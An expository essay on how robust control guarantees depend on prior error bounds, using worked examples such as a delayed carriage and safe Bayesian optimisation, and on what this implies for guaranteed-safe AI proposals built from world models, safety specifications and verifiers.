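# Robust control's need for prior error bounds, and what it means for guaranteed-safe AI

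## The robust control pattern and the guaranteed-safe AI proposal

Robust control is a branch of control engineering that designs controllers for systems whose behaviour the designer knows only approximately. It usually produces a controller and a proof that the controller works for every system within a stated distance of a mathematical model. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems a similar proof, relative to a mathematical description of the world they act in. Either proof holds in reality only if reality falls within the range the model allows, and someone has to establish that by other means. Control engineers have worked with this dependence since the 1970s.

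### Feedback, stability and the origin of robust control

In control theory, the plant is the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a room, a telescope or a factory. The controller is the device or program that chooses the plant's input. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) describes feedback as the controller comparing the measured output with the desired value and computing a correction from the difference. A thermostat works this way. Engineers call this a closed loop because each correction changes the output, which is then used to compute the next correction.

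A loop is stable if disturbances die away and its signals stay bounded. Feedback can create or destroy stability. In a shower at the end of a long pipe, for example, the temperature changes some seconds after the bather turns the tap. If the water is cold, the bather turns the tap towards hot, notices no change, and turns it further. Seconds later the water scalds, and turning the tap sharply back starts the next swing. A patient bather who makes small turns reaches a comfortable temperature despite the same delay.

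Robust control grew out of a failure to account for errors in the model. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, date the shift to 1975. For some fifteen years before that, theorists had developed methods that guaranteed a stable and even optimal controller, provided the designer started with a sufficiently accurate model. The leading method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, minimises an average cost for a linear model with random noise. When engineers tried it on realistic problems, the results were disappointing because the controllers were optimal for models that were slightly wrong. In one design study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. In 1978 John Doyle published a simple counterexample showing that arbitrarily small perturbations can destabilise an optimal design, as Parrilo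 (2019) summarises it in *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals*.

### Nominal model, uncertainty set, conditional guarantee

A robust control argument starts from a nominal model, the single best model of the plant, which is usually much simpler than the plant itself. Doyle and colleagues distinguish the real physical system, an idealised physical picture of it, the equations that describe that picture, and the reduced equations that the designer can handle. Each step leaves out some behaviour, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics.

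A teaching example by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, shows how much the omitted part of a model can matter. A motor turns a beam, and the nominal model treats the beam as rigid. On that model, their first controller tracks commands within a fraction of a second and suppresses disturbances well. But the real beam bends, and once they add a single bending motion to the model, the same controller makes the loop unstable.

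Even a better model leaves something out, so robust control adds a description of how wrong the nominal model may be. Parrilo describes robustness as modeling the system and its uncertainty simultaneously, and he distinguishes two ways of doing so. A set-based description allows the unknown part to be anything in a given set, and the analysis considers the worst case. A probabilistic description adds a distribution over the set. The classical theory is set-based. Its uncertainty set contains every system within a stated distance of the nominal model, and the error bound is the number or function that sets this distance.

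Distance here usually means relative error at each frequency. A linear system answers a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, altered in size and timing. One complex number per frequency, P(jω), records both alterations, where ω is the frequency in radians per second; P(s) denotes the function as a whole. If P is the nominal model and P̃ the real plant, the bound takes the form

|P̃(jω)/P(jω) − 1| ≤ |W(jω)| for every ω.

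The designer chooses W. It normally grows with frequency, because models that predict slow movements well tend to predict fast ones badly.

The last part is the guarantee, a proof that the loop is stable for every member of the uncertainty set. Dahleh and colleagues derive the standard test from a small-gain argument. Let C be the controller and let H = PC/(1 + PC) describe how the output of the nominal loop follows the desired value. Each time a disturbance passes through the modelling error and round the nominal loop, its size is multiplied by at most |W(jω)| × |H(jω)|. If this product is below 1 at every frequency, the disturbance shrinks with each circuit, and every loop in the set is stable provided that the nominal loop is. Doyle and colleagues prove that the test is also necessary for this kind of set, meaning that if it fails, the loop is unstable for some member of the set.

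Dahleh and colleagues redesign their beam controller this way. They keep the rigid model, choose an error bound large enough to cover the bending, and find a controller that passes the test. The new controller responds far more slowly than the first.

Such a proof guarantees the property for the real plant only if the plant belongs to the uncertainty set. The coverage assumption is that it does.

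### A worked example: an integrator with a delay

Suppose a carriage on a rail moves at exactly the commanded speed u. Its position y is the integral of u, so the nominal model is P(s) = 1/s. The controller commands a speed proportional to the remaining distance from the target r, u = k(r − y), where a larger gain k means a higher speed for the same distance. On the nominal model, that distance shrinks as e^(−kt). Every positive k gives a stable loop and a larger k gets the carriage there sooner, so the nominal model gives no reason to stop at k = 10 or at k = 1,000.

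The real carriage reacts late because computing and transmitting a command takes time. Suppose the delay τ is constant and the designer believes it is at most T seconds. The real plant is then P̃(s) = e^(−τs)/s, and the relative error is |e^(−jωτ) − 1|. This is the straight-line distance between two points on the unit circle separated by an arc of length ωτ. A chord is never longer than its arc, so the relative error is at most ωτ ≤ ωT, which gives the error bound |W(jω)| = ωT.

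With C = k the nominal loop has H(s) = k/(s + k), whose size at frequency ω is k/√(ω² + k²). The small-gain test therefore asks whether

kT × ω/√(ω² + k²) < 1 for every ω.

The fraction is always below 1 and approaches 1 as the frequency grows. The condition holds at every frequency if kT is at most 1, and fails at some high frequency if kT is larger. So the test certifies every gain up to 1/T. If the designer takes T = 0.1 s, the gain k = 10 passes.

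For a system this simple the exact limit is also available. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, gives the classical rule: the delay that a loop tolerates equals its phase margin (how much further the returning signal could lag before the loop loses stability) divided by the frequency at which the loop neither amplifies nor attenuates. Here the phase margin is a quarter of a cycle, π/2, and the frequency is k. The loop is stable as long as kτ stays below π/2, about 1.57. Fridman and Selivanov (2025), in *Using Delay for Control*, give the same threshold for the equation x′(t) = −x(t − h), which describes the carriage once time is measured in units of 1/k. They also give the point, at 1/e or about 0.37, where the response begins to oscillate. With k = 10 the results are these:

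| Real delay | k × delay | Inside the uncertainty set for T = 0.1 s? | What the carriage does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 s | 0.3 | Yes | Settles without overshooting |
| 0.10 s | 1.0 | Yes | Overshoots, then settles |
| 0.15 s | 1.5 | No | Swings for a long time, then settles |
| 0.20 s | 2.0 | No | Swings ever more widely |

With a delay of 0.2 s, each swing takes about three quarters of a second and is nearly twice as wide as the one before. The derivation contains no mistake, since the chord is still shorter than the arc, H is k/(s + k), and the product is below 1 at every frequency. But its premise that the delay is at most 0.1 s is false, and no later step could test that premise.

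The third row of the table shows conservatism, which is performance given up, or guarantees lost, because the uncertainty set is larger than the real error requires. If the delay really is at most 0.1 s, every gain below 15.7 is safe, but the test certifies gains only up to 10. This is because ωT bounds only the size of the error, not its timing, so the set also contains plants that no delay could produce, and the proof has to hold for them as well. How much the designer loses depends on the choice of W. Doyle and colleagues cover the same range of delays, 0 to 0.1 s, with W(s) = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1), which is also a valid error bound but certifies gains only up to about 9.1 for the carriage.

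The test's conservatism happens to protect the carriage when the delay is 0.15 s, but a designer cannot plan on that. Calculating the extra margin requires the exact limit, which is easy to find for one integrator and one delay but unknown for most real plants. A designer who knew the exact limit would have little need for the test.

### What the engineer has to supply

The certified gain is 1/T, and T is the only quantity in that formula that comes from the real carriage. Halving T doubles the permitted gain. The error bound therefore determines how well the system may perform, so everyone involved has a reason to prefer a small one.

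Safonov and Fan write of the optimal designs that failed in the 1970s that designers cannot merely assume a model is accurate enough, because its quantitative accuracy largely determines what feedback can achieve. Robust control improves on the older methods by assuming only that the model is accurate to within a given bound. This weaker assumption is much easier to defend, but it is still a claim about the plant that has to be in place before the design begins, so a robust design cannot be more reliable than its prior bound.

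Smith and Doyle (1992) write in *Model Validation* that once the engineer is confident of the model, the theory supplies techniques for designing loops that are robust in theory, but it makes "no statements about the performance or the stability of the actual physical system". The engineer must first identify the uncertainty in some other way, and experiments can refute the result but never confirm it. This admission goes against their own interest, since both contributed to the theory. Doyle and colleagues also write in their textbook that going from any model to the real system always takes a "leap of faith", which good modelling can make more manageable but cannot remove.

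None of this counts against robust control as engineering. Many plants have delays that engineers can measure with an oscilloscope and parts with tolerances listed on a data sheet, so assuming an error bound for such a plant is only a small leap.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to bring guarantees of this general form to advanced AI. The position paper has seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The first author, David Dalrymple, works at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. They object that testers may miss dangerous behaviour even when they search for it, and that any conclusion from tests assumes the system will meet similar inputs in use. For the most capable systems, they want a quantitative guarantee in advance, built from three components.

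The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It has to predict what would happen if the system took a given action, in enough detail to describe the outcomes that matter. It also has to represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a single probability. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

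In the proposal's example of a self-driving car, the specification is a ranked set of rules for lawful and safe driving. The world model describes the rest of the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other people. The proof need not account for how the AI system was built. If the verifier can prove that the system meets the specification under the world model, the guarantee holds even if the system is an uninterpretable neural network.

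"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed-safe AI system (Definition 3.1) as one with a quantitative guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The model and the specification may each be a single one, a set or a distribution. The definition also sets a criterion for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative assurance with respect to the world model, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and should "if feasible" over-approximate them conservatively.

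The last criterion brings the proposal closest to robust control. A model over-approximates conservatively when it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. A proof that holds for everything the model allows therefore holds for everything that can happen. The bound ωT over-approximates the carriage in this way, since it admits every delay up to T and many plants that are not delays.

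But the qualification matters, because robust control requires the corresponding step. If the uncertainty set leaves out the real plant, the proof does not apply to that plant. Under Definition 3.1, if over-approximation is infeasible, a system could apparently still qualify with a world model that only approximates the relevant effects. The proof would then hold for the model, but the size of the model's error would be unknown.

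### How far the two patterns match

| Robust control | Guaranteed-safe AI | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The part of the world that the AI system affects | Analogy |
| Controller | The AI system | Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers as a case |
| Nominal model | A single world model | Analogy |
| Uncertainty set | A set of world models, or of behaviours within one | Analogy |
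| Error bound | The extent of the over-approximation | Analogy |
| Stability requirement | Safety specification | Dalrymple and colleagues cite controller design |
| Small-gain test | Verifier | Analogy |
| Coverage assumption | The claim that the world model includes all relevant effects | Analogy, based on the third criterion of Definition 3.1 |

Dalrymple and colleagues draw some of these links themselves. They cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as cases where engineers have built world models by hand, for operating environments that are known or controllable. They say that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design, and they mention guarantees that a controller will keep a physical system inside a safe region. They also say that a world model's assumptions may hold only part of the time. The rows marked as analogy come from comparing the two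 fields' definitions, so the 2024 paper is not a source for them.

The best of the analogies is between an uncertainty set and a set of world models, because the logic is identical. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest that the world model list a class of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against every combination, just as robust control checks a controller against every plant in the uncertainty set. Both guarantees cover only what is in the set, so they don't apply to a person who does something outside the class or to the carriage with a delay of 0.2 s.

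The error bound translates less well. For the carriage, it is a number of seconds that an engineer can check against a measurement. Definition 3.1 has no such unit, and it is hard to say what it would mean for an economy or a hospital to lie within a given distance of its model. The paper's closest equivalent is a simple illustration. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a policy safe for n steps relative to the model, then the policy should be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that is about 37 per cent; to reach 99 per cent, ε has to be about one in a hundred thousand. The calculation is correct and useful, but ε, like T, comes from outside the proof, and the guarantee is very sensitive to it.

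Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that the dangerous scenarios presuppose an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such a system is possible, good enough world models must be possible too. They may well be right that such models can exist, but a guarantee also requires the developers to have one, with a defensible limit on its error, before they rely on the system.

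Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI reply more broadly that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage, because an engineer who reads "the delay is at most 0.1 s" in a design document knows what to measure. The LQG designers of the early 1970s could not offer engineers that guidance. But an assumption can be written down and still be false, as the carriage designer's was.

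## Writing the guarantee with its assumptions stated

The sentence "this carriage is safe" gives nobody anything to measure unless it includes the carriage designer's written premise. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A usable guarantee has the form "if the real system lies in this uncertainty set, the probability of harm is at most p". Anyone who relies on it also needs to know how likely the real system is to lie outside that set.

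### Adding the doubt about the premise

Let d be the probability that the real system lies outside the uncertainty set. Harm can occur inside the set or outside it, so

P(harm) = P(harm | inside) × (1 − d) + P(harm | outside) × d.

The proof limits the first conditional probability to p. It gives no information about the second, which could be as high as 1. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ p(1 − d) + d = p + d − pd ≤ p + d.

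If p is one in a million and d is one in a hundred, the total is 0.010001. Tightening the proof until p is one in a billion lowers the total by about one part in ten thousand, while halving d roughly halves the total.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) derives the same formula from an expert's beliefs. The expert states confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y, and nothing more. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this statement assigns the remaining probability x to a system that fails every time. The overall probability of failure is then x + y − xy, which is never less than x. To claim a failure probability of one in a thousand outright, the expert needs 99.91 per cent confidence that the true figure is below one in ten thousand.

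Bishop and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in ten thousand, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in a thousand would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted that. But Bishop and colleagues could not find a clear statement of how confident the assessor was in the new figure.

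Still, weakening the claim was sensible, and the carriage designer can do something similar by raising T from 0.1 to 0.2 s. The test then certifies gains only up to 5, but fewer real delays fall outside the set.

Setting the probability of harm outside the set to 1 is pessimistic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) keeps it as a separate term. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, even on these generous assumptions. A developer may use a figure below 1 for harm outside the set, but it needs support that does not depend on the set, such as a buffer at the end of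 the rail that stops the carriage whatever the delay. Ord and colleagues also distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation failures but does not reduce the other two.

In practice d combines several doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The conclusion of this part was that an AI model could not give serious help to cyberattackers. It had seven components, and 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each, since seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to almost 5 per cent. They caution that this holds for an argument that needs every component, and that several independent arguments for one claim might give more confidence.

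### When the premise can fail at every step

The carriage's delay is constant, so whether it exceeds 0.1 s does not depend on how long the carriage runs. If the commands travelled over a busy network, the delay would vary, and any command could be delayed by more than 0.1 s, violating the premise. A written guarantee has to distinguish these cases because the chance of a violation grows with running time only in the second.

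Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, make the difference visible in one formula. If f is the failure rate of faulty software, the probability of surviving n independent demands is

P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − f)ⁿ.

Only the second term decays as n grows. With 99 per cent confidence that an airliner's software is fault-free, the probability of no failure stays above 99 per cent over the hundreds of millions of flights that the type may make. Treating that one-off doubt of 1 per cent as a risk on every flight would wrongly give a survival probability of about 0.004 per cent after only a thousand flights.

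The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues concerns a premise that can fail at every step, namely that the world model is right. If the model has been right so far, the chance that it is also right at the next step is at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these chances over n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the model is right at every step, in which case the proof covers the real run.

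| ε per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% | below 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The multiplication works only if ε limits the chance of error at each step given everything that has happened before it. For example, a model might go wrong exactly once in every thousand-step run, with every step equally likely. No run is then error-free, but the chance of an error at any particular step, judged before the run, is one in a thousand, and multiplying would give the table's 37 per cent. The conditional bound fails because, after 999 clean steps, the chance of an error at the last one is 1.

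Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, impose this condition in their analysis of software that stands between an AI agent and its tools. At each step, the probability that some assumption fails, given the history, must be at most that step's ε. Summing these limits bounds the probability that any assumption fails over the whole run, even if the errors are not independent. For n steps with a constant ε, the bound is nε. It is uninformative once it exceeds 1, so a constant ε above zero cannot give a guarantee for unlimited time. They also require ε to be an externally justified bound, "not a frequency copied from one finite experiment".

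Small risks at each step can add up to a large one, even when a safeguard uses the true probability of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent choosing among ten actions for up to 25 steps, where too large a reward caused an explosion. One safeguard rejected every action whose true probability of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold. With a low threshold the agent almost never died, but with a threshold of 0.1 it died often. As they note, 25 actions that each carry a risk of 0.1 kill the agent with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, about 0.93.

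### How prediction error adds up over the horizon

"Wrong with probability ε" still needs a definition, because a model that predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains. The usual measure of the model's error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the predicted distribution for the next state is within ε of the true one, the two share at least 1 − ε of their probability.

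Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow this shared part through time. After one step it is at least 1 − ε. The next step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of what was shared before, so after n steps at least (1 − ε)ⁿ remains. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the corresponding result for whole histories, which is what a safety claim needs, since harm may occur at any point in the run. If p is the proved bound on harm within n steps in the model, then in the real system

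P(harm within n steps) ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ p + nε.

The simple sum is nearly exact while nε is small. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, it gives 0.1, against 0.095 for the sharper expression. At 2,000 steps, it gives 2, which is not a valid probability, while the sharper expression gives 0.86, which also offers little assurance.

No derivation can improve the formula in general. Bian and Abate show this with a system that has an accident with probability ε at every step and a model in which accidents never happen. The model's probability of an accident within n steps is zero, while the real system's is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

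The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate approximate a model of a resort's weather by dividing humidity into 1,000 bands. In the simplified model, the chance of two consecutive rainy days within three days is 0.365437, with a stated error of at most 0.003. The exact answer is 0.365845, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound. But they could calculate ε because the "real" weather in their example was also a set of equations.

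A guarantee that gives ε is incomplete unless it also names the distance that ε bounds. Some authors use a weaker distance, which compares only the probabilities of moving into certain whole groups of states. Bian and Abate construct a case where, for any ε above zero, two states are within ε of each other on this weaker distance, yet one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other never reaches it.

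### What three kinds of error claim license

Developers often have an error figure from past data, usually an average. Suppose a model errs with probability 0.1 in one rare kind of situation, which makes up 1 per cent of the data, and never errs elsewhere. Its average error is 0.001. But if the deployed policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions) always keeps the system in that situation, ε is 0.1, and the chance of completing 25 steps without an error is about 7 per cent.

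Ross and Bagnell (2012) analyse this mismatch in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They illustrate it with a helicopter whose model is learned from flights near a desired path. The policy computed from that model flies the helicopter into regions where the model is poor. Their bound multiplies the average error by c, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. In the example above, c is 100. It can be arbitrarily large, and nobody knows it before choosing the policy. Optimisation can itself cause the mismatch, because it tends to favour plans whose results the model overrates.

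The table applies the same reasoning to harm over n steps.

| Error claim | What it states | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform worst-case bound | The error is at most ε in every situation in the domain | Harm at most p + nε, for any policy that stays in the domain |
| High-probability bound | With probability at least 1 − δ, the uniform bound holds for the whole run | Harm at most p + nε + δ |
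| Average error | The error averages ε over a data set | Harm at most p + cnε if c is known; otherwise no bound |

The carriage's ωT is a uniform bound because it holds at every frequency and for every constant delay up to T. An average would be enough if it were taken over the situations the deployed policy visits, because c would then be 1. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a bound of this form for expected reward. But measuring that average requires real observations from those situations.

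In a high-probability bound, the position of the words "with probability" determines whether the failure probability δ applies once to all times together or separately at each time. Bengio and colleagues estimate harm using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is high enough at all times, so the chance that it is ever too low is at most δ. The result requires the true theory to have had a nonzero prior probability, which is a coverage assumption in Bayesian form.

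Conformal prediction, which uses a sample of past errors to set a limit on the next one, usually gives a weaker guarantee. In the version that *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes, the limit covers a new case with probability at least 1 − δ, and that statement itself holds with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample. A bound on the probability that any of many new cases exceeds the limit includes β once but adds δ for each case. If δ is 1 per cent, the δ terms for 1,000 cases add up to 10, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses this two-level form because its controller keeps one fixed sample throughout operation. It also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the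 sample and are independent of it, and the written guarantee should include that assumption too.

### A template

The right-hand column fills in the entries for the carriage, with invented measurements.

| Entry | Carriage example |
|---|---|
| Property and policy | The loop is stable with u = 10(r − y) |
| Model | P(s) = 1/s |
| Uncertainty set | Every plant whose relative error is at most 0.1ω at each frequency ω; this includes all constant delays up to 0.1 s |
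| Source of the bound | Timing of 5,000 commands on the installed hardware; longest delay 0.06 s |
| Domain | Loads up to 20 kg, this motor and software version, no other traffic on the control network |
| Horizon | One year of operation |
| Residual probability | p = 0, because the proof covers every member of the set; d = 0.01 that the plant leaves the set during the year; total 0.01 |

For a system that acts in steps, the last entry also needs ε, the distance that defines ε, and the sum over the horizon. Sometimes nobody can justify a value for d. Zhong and Zhu treat a failure mode that the model omits as an error in the specification, whose probability is unknown until someone models it. The entry should then be "not quantified", and the guarantee stays conditional: if the system is in the set, the probability of harm is at most p.

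## Finding a source for the error bound

In the template, the carriage designer gives 5,000 timed commands as the source of the error bound, with a longest delay of 0.06 s. These timings can't rule out a later delay of 0.11 s, so to conclude that delays never exceed 0.1 s, the designer has to rely on something known before taking any measurements. All the usual methods of obtaining an error bound rely on such prior knowledge. They differ in what the engineer has to know and how well anyone can defend it.

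### Component tolerances and physical law

The most direct source is a list of parts and their maximum delays. Suppose the manufacturers' data sheets allow 20 ms for reading the carriage's position, 30 ms for computing a command, 10 ms for sending it and 40 ms for the motor drive to respond. The total is 100 ms, so T = 0.1 s. This argument assumes that the list includes every part that adds delay, and that each part stays within its tolerance at the carriage's operating loads and temperatures. An engineer can examine both assumptions part by part.

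Physics supplies similar limits. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) prove that a controller can keep a partly unknown system safe while it learns. Their assumptions include a known limit on how fast the system's state can change. For a quadcopter, one of their test cases, an engineer could work out much of that limit from the thrust of the motors and the mass of the frame. But the theorem also requires a limit on the norm of the unknown dynamics, a more abstract quantity that data sheets don't list.

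### Worst-case identification

An engineer who has no data sheet for the whole plant can still apply test inputs and record its response. Around 1990, Helmicki, Jacobson and Nett developed worst-case identification, which turns such records into a hard error bound for robust control. The method requires prior limits on the plant's gain, on how quickly its response decays, and on the measurement noise.

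A simplified version shows what these limits do. The engineer gives the plant one short impulse and records the response at n successive instants, with an error of at most E each time. The prior knowledge is that the response at instant k is never larger than Mrᵏ, where r is below 1. At any frequency, the recorded part then contributes at most nE to the model's error, and the unrecorded tail contributes at most

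Mrⁿ + Mrⁿ⁺¹ + … = Mrⁿ/(1 − r).

With M = 1 and ten recorded instants, the tail is at most 0.002 if r = 0.5, but it could be as large as 3.5 if r = 0.9. We cannot tell which value of r is right from ten readings that halve each time, because an echo arriving at the eleventh instant would not change any of them.

### Why samples cannot bound a slope

A simple example of the same difficulty is a pipe that has to stay below 30 °C along its whole length. Thermometers one metre apart all read exactly 20 °C. If the temperature changes by at most L degrees per metre, it can reach at most 20 + L/2 °C, midway between two thermometers. For L = 10 that maximum is 25 °C, so the pipe is safe. For L = 40 it is 40 °C, so the same readings don't guarantee safety.

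The readings cannot supply L. The steepest slope between neighbouring thermometers is zero here, and this is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Whatever value of L anyone proposes, a narrow hot spot with steeper sides fits between two thermometers and leaves every reading at 20 °C. Placing the thermometers 10 cm apart helps, since L = 40 now allows only 22 °C, but a slope of 200 degrees per metre would still reach 30 °C. (In several dimensions the number of thermometers required also grows very fast.)

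A limit K on how quickly the slope changes would help. Somewhere between two thermometers a distance h apart, the slope equals the average slope across the gap, so the slope can't exceed that average by more than Kh anywhere in the gap. But the readings bound K no better than they bounded L. Each further limit of this kind has the same problem, until someone supplies a number that doesn't come from the readings. For a solid steel bar, the power of the heaters and the conductivity of steel would provide one.

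Control engineers have long used slope limits in this way, together with limits on noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, credit Milanese and Novara with popularising the approach in 2004. They also point out that estimating the slope from data is unsuitable when no test may fail, because every sample used for the estimate has to be safe before the estimate exists.

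### Gaussian-process bounds and the norm

Many learning-based controllers use Gaussian-process regression, which fits a curve to noisy data. At each input x it gives a prediction μ(x) and a width σ(x), which grows with distance from the data. To turn the width into a guarantee, the designer needs a multiplier β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x,

where f is the unknown function. The proved formulas have the form β = B + (a noise term). The designer can calculate the noise term from the data, δ and a limit on the noise. B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a single number that measures how large and how rough a function is. Its full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, and its value depends on the kernel, a formula the designer chooses for how closely the values at two inputs are related.

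*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that the guarantee makes no probabilistic assumption about f, so it holds even if an adversary chooses f, as long as the norm of f stays within the limit set by B. All of the prior knowledge about f is therefore in B.

For data without noise, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give a form of the bound that makes the regress visible. Let s be the curve with the smallest norm that passes through all the samples. Then

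|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) × √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²),

where P(x) depends only on the kernel and on where the samples lie. The designer can calculate ‖s‖, and it is never larger than ‖f‖. The possible error therefore depends on the part of the norm that the samples have missed, just as the pipe's safety depends on what happens between the thermometers.

A norm is also harder to judge than a slope, which has a unit and a physical meaning. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say they know of no way to derive a norm limit from ordinary engineering knowledge, whereas engineers can derive a slope limit from physics or detailed simulations. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) still describes the standard safety derivations as relying on a known or estimated norm bound.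 It adds that finding a slope limit is not trivial in practice either.

### Experiments with guessed norms

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a machine by trial and error while trying never to run it at a dangerous setting. After each trial, the algorithm updates a Gaussian-process model of the machine's performance and tries only settings whose worst plausible performance stays above a safety threshold. Researchers have applied SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, to robots and to deep brain stimulation, where they have no practice run in which to discover that B is wrong.

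Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong B. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and gave each a safety threshold slightly below its average value. They ran every version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. In theory, the versions that used a norm bound should violate the threshold in at most 1 per cent of runs.

| Version | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
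|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| B = 10, the true norm | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| B = 20, twice the true norm | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Slope and noise limits, no norm | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

In the second row, the failure rate averaged over all functions is below the guaranteed 1 per cent. This does not show that the guarantee held, because the theorem bounds the failure rate for each function separately. A user who owns one machine may own the one that fails in 13 per cent of runs.

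Overestimating the norm is safe, but when B was twice the true value, about two thirds of the runs never began to explore. Even with the correct norm, 30 per cent never did. This explains why practitioners avoid the proved formula for β. Published implementations set β to 2, 3 or 4, and Fiedler and colleagues found none that used the theoretical value. In a separate test with β = 2, the true function left the supposedly safe band in 27 per cent of data sets on average.

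The last row describes their own algorithm, which decides what is safe from a slope limit and a noise limit alone. It had no violations, which follows from a short proof if both limits are correct. In the experiments the slope limit was correct because they calculated it from the true function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent, which no user could do. The row does show that, for someone who has a slope limit, it restricts exploration far less than a norm limit does.

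Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, saw the same pattern in simulated robots and vehicles. SafeOpt often violated the safety limit when the guessed norm was small, for example by crashing a lunar lander, and mostly explored little or stopped early when it was large.

### Estimating the norm

Since guessing works badly, several groups have tried to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) was an early attempt. The 2025 algorithm by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, calculates their norms and takes a value near the top of the list as B. They tested it on 200 functions with known norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for two of them, while the guarantee allowed for about 20.

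But they generated the test functions in much the same way as the comparison functions, and their theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the comparison functions' norms. They acknowledge that this assumption imposes a prior, because a real machine's function is fixed and nobody can sample from whatever process produced it.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. They simulate many functions that fit the data and use the highest and lowest values at each input as the error band. This method works with sudden jumps, and they used it to tune a real pendulum without any violations. It requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and they state that the guarantee depends on this modelling choice.

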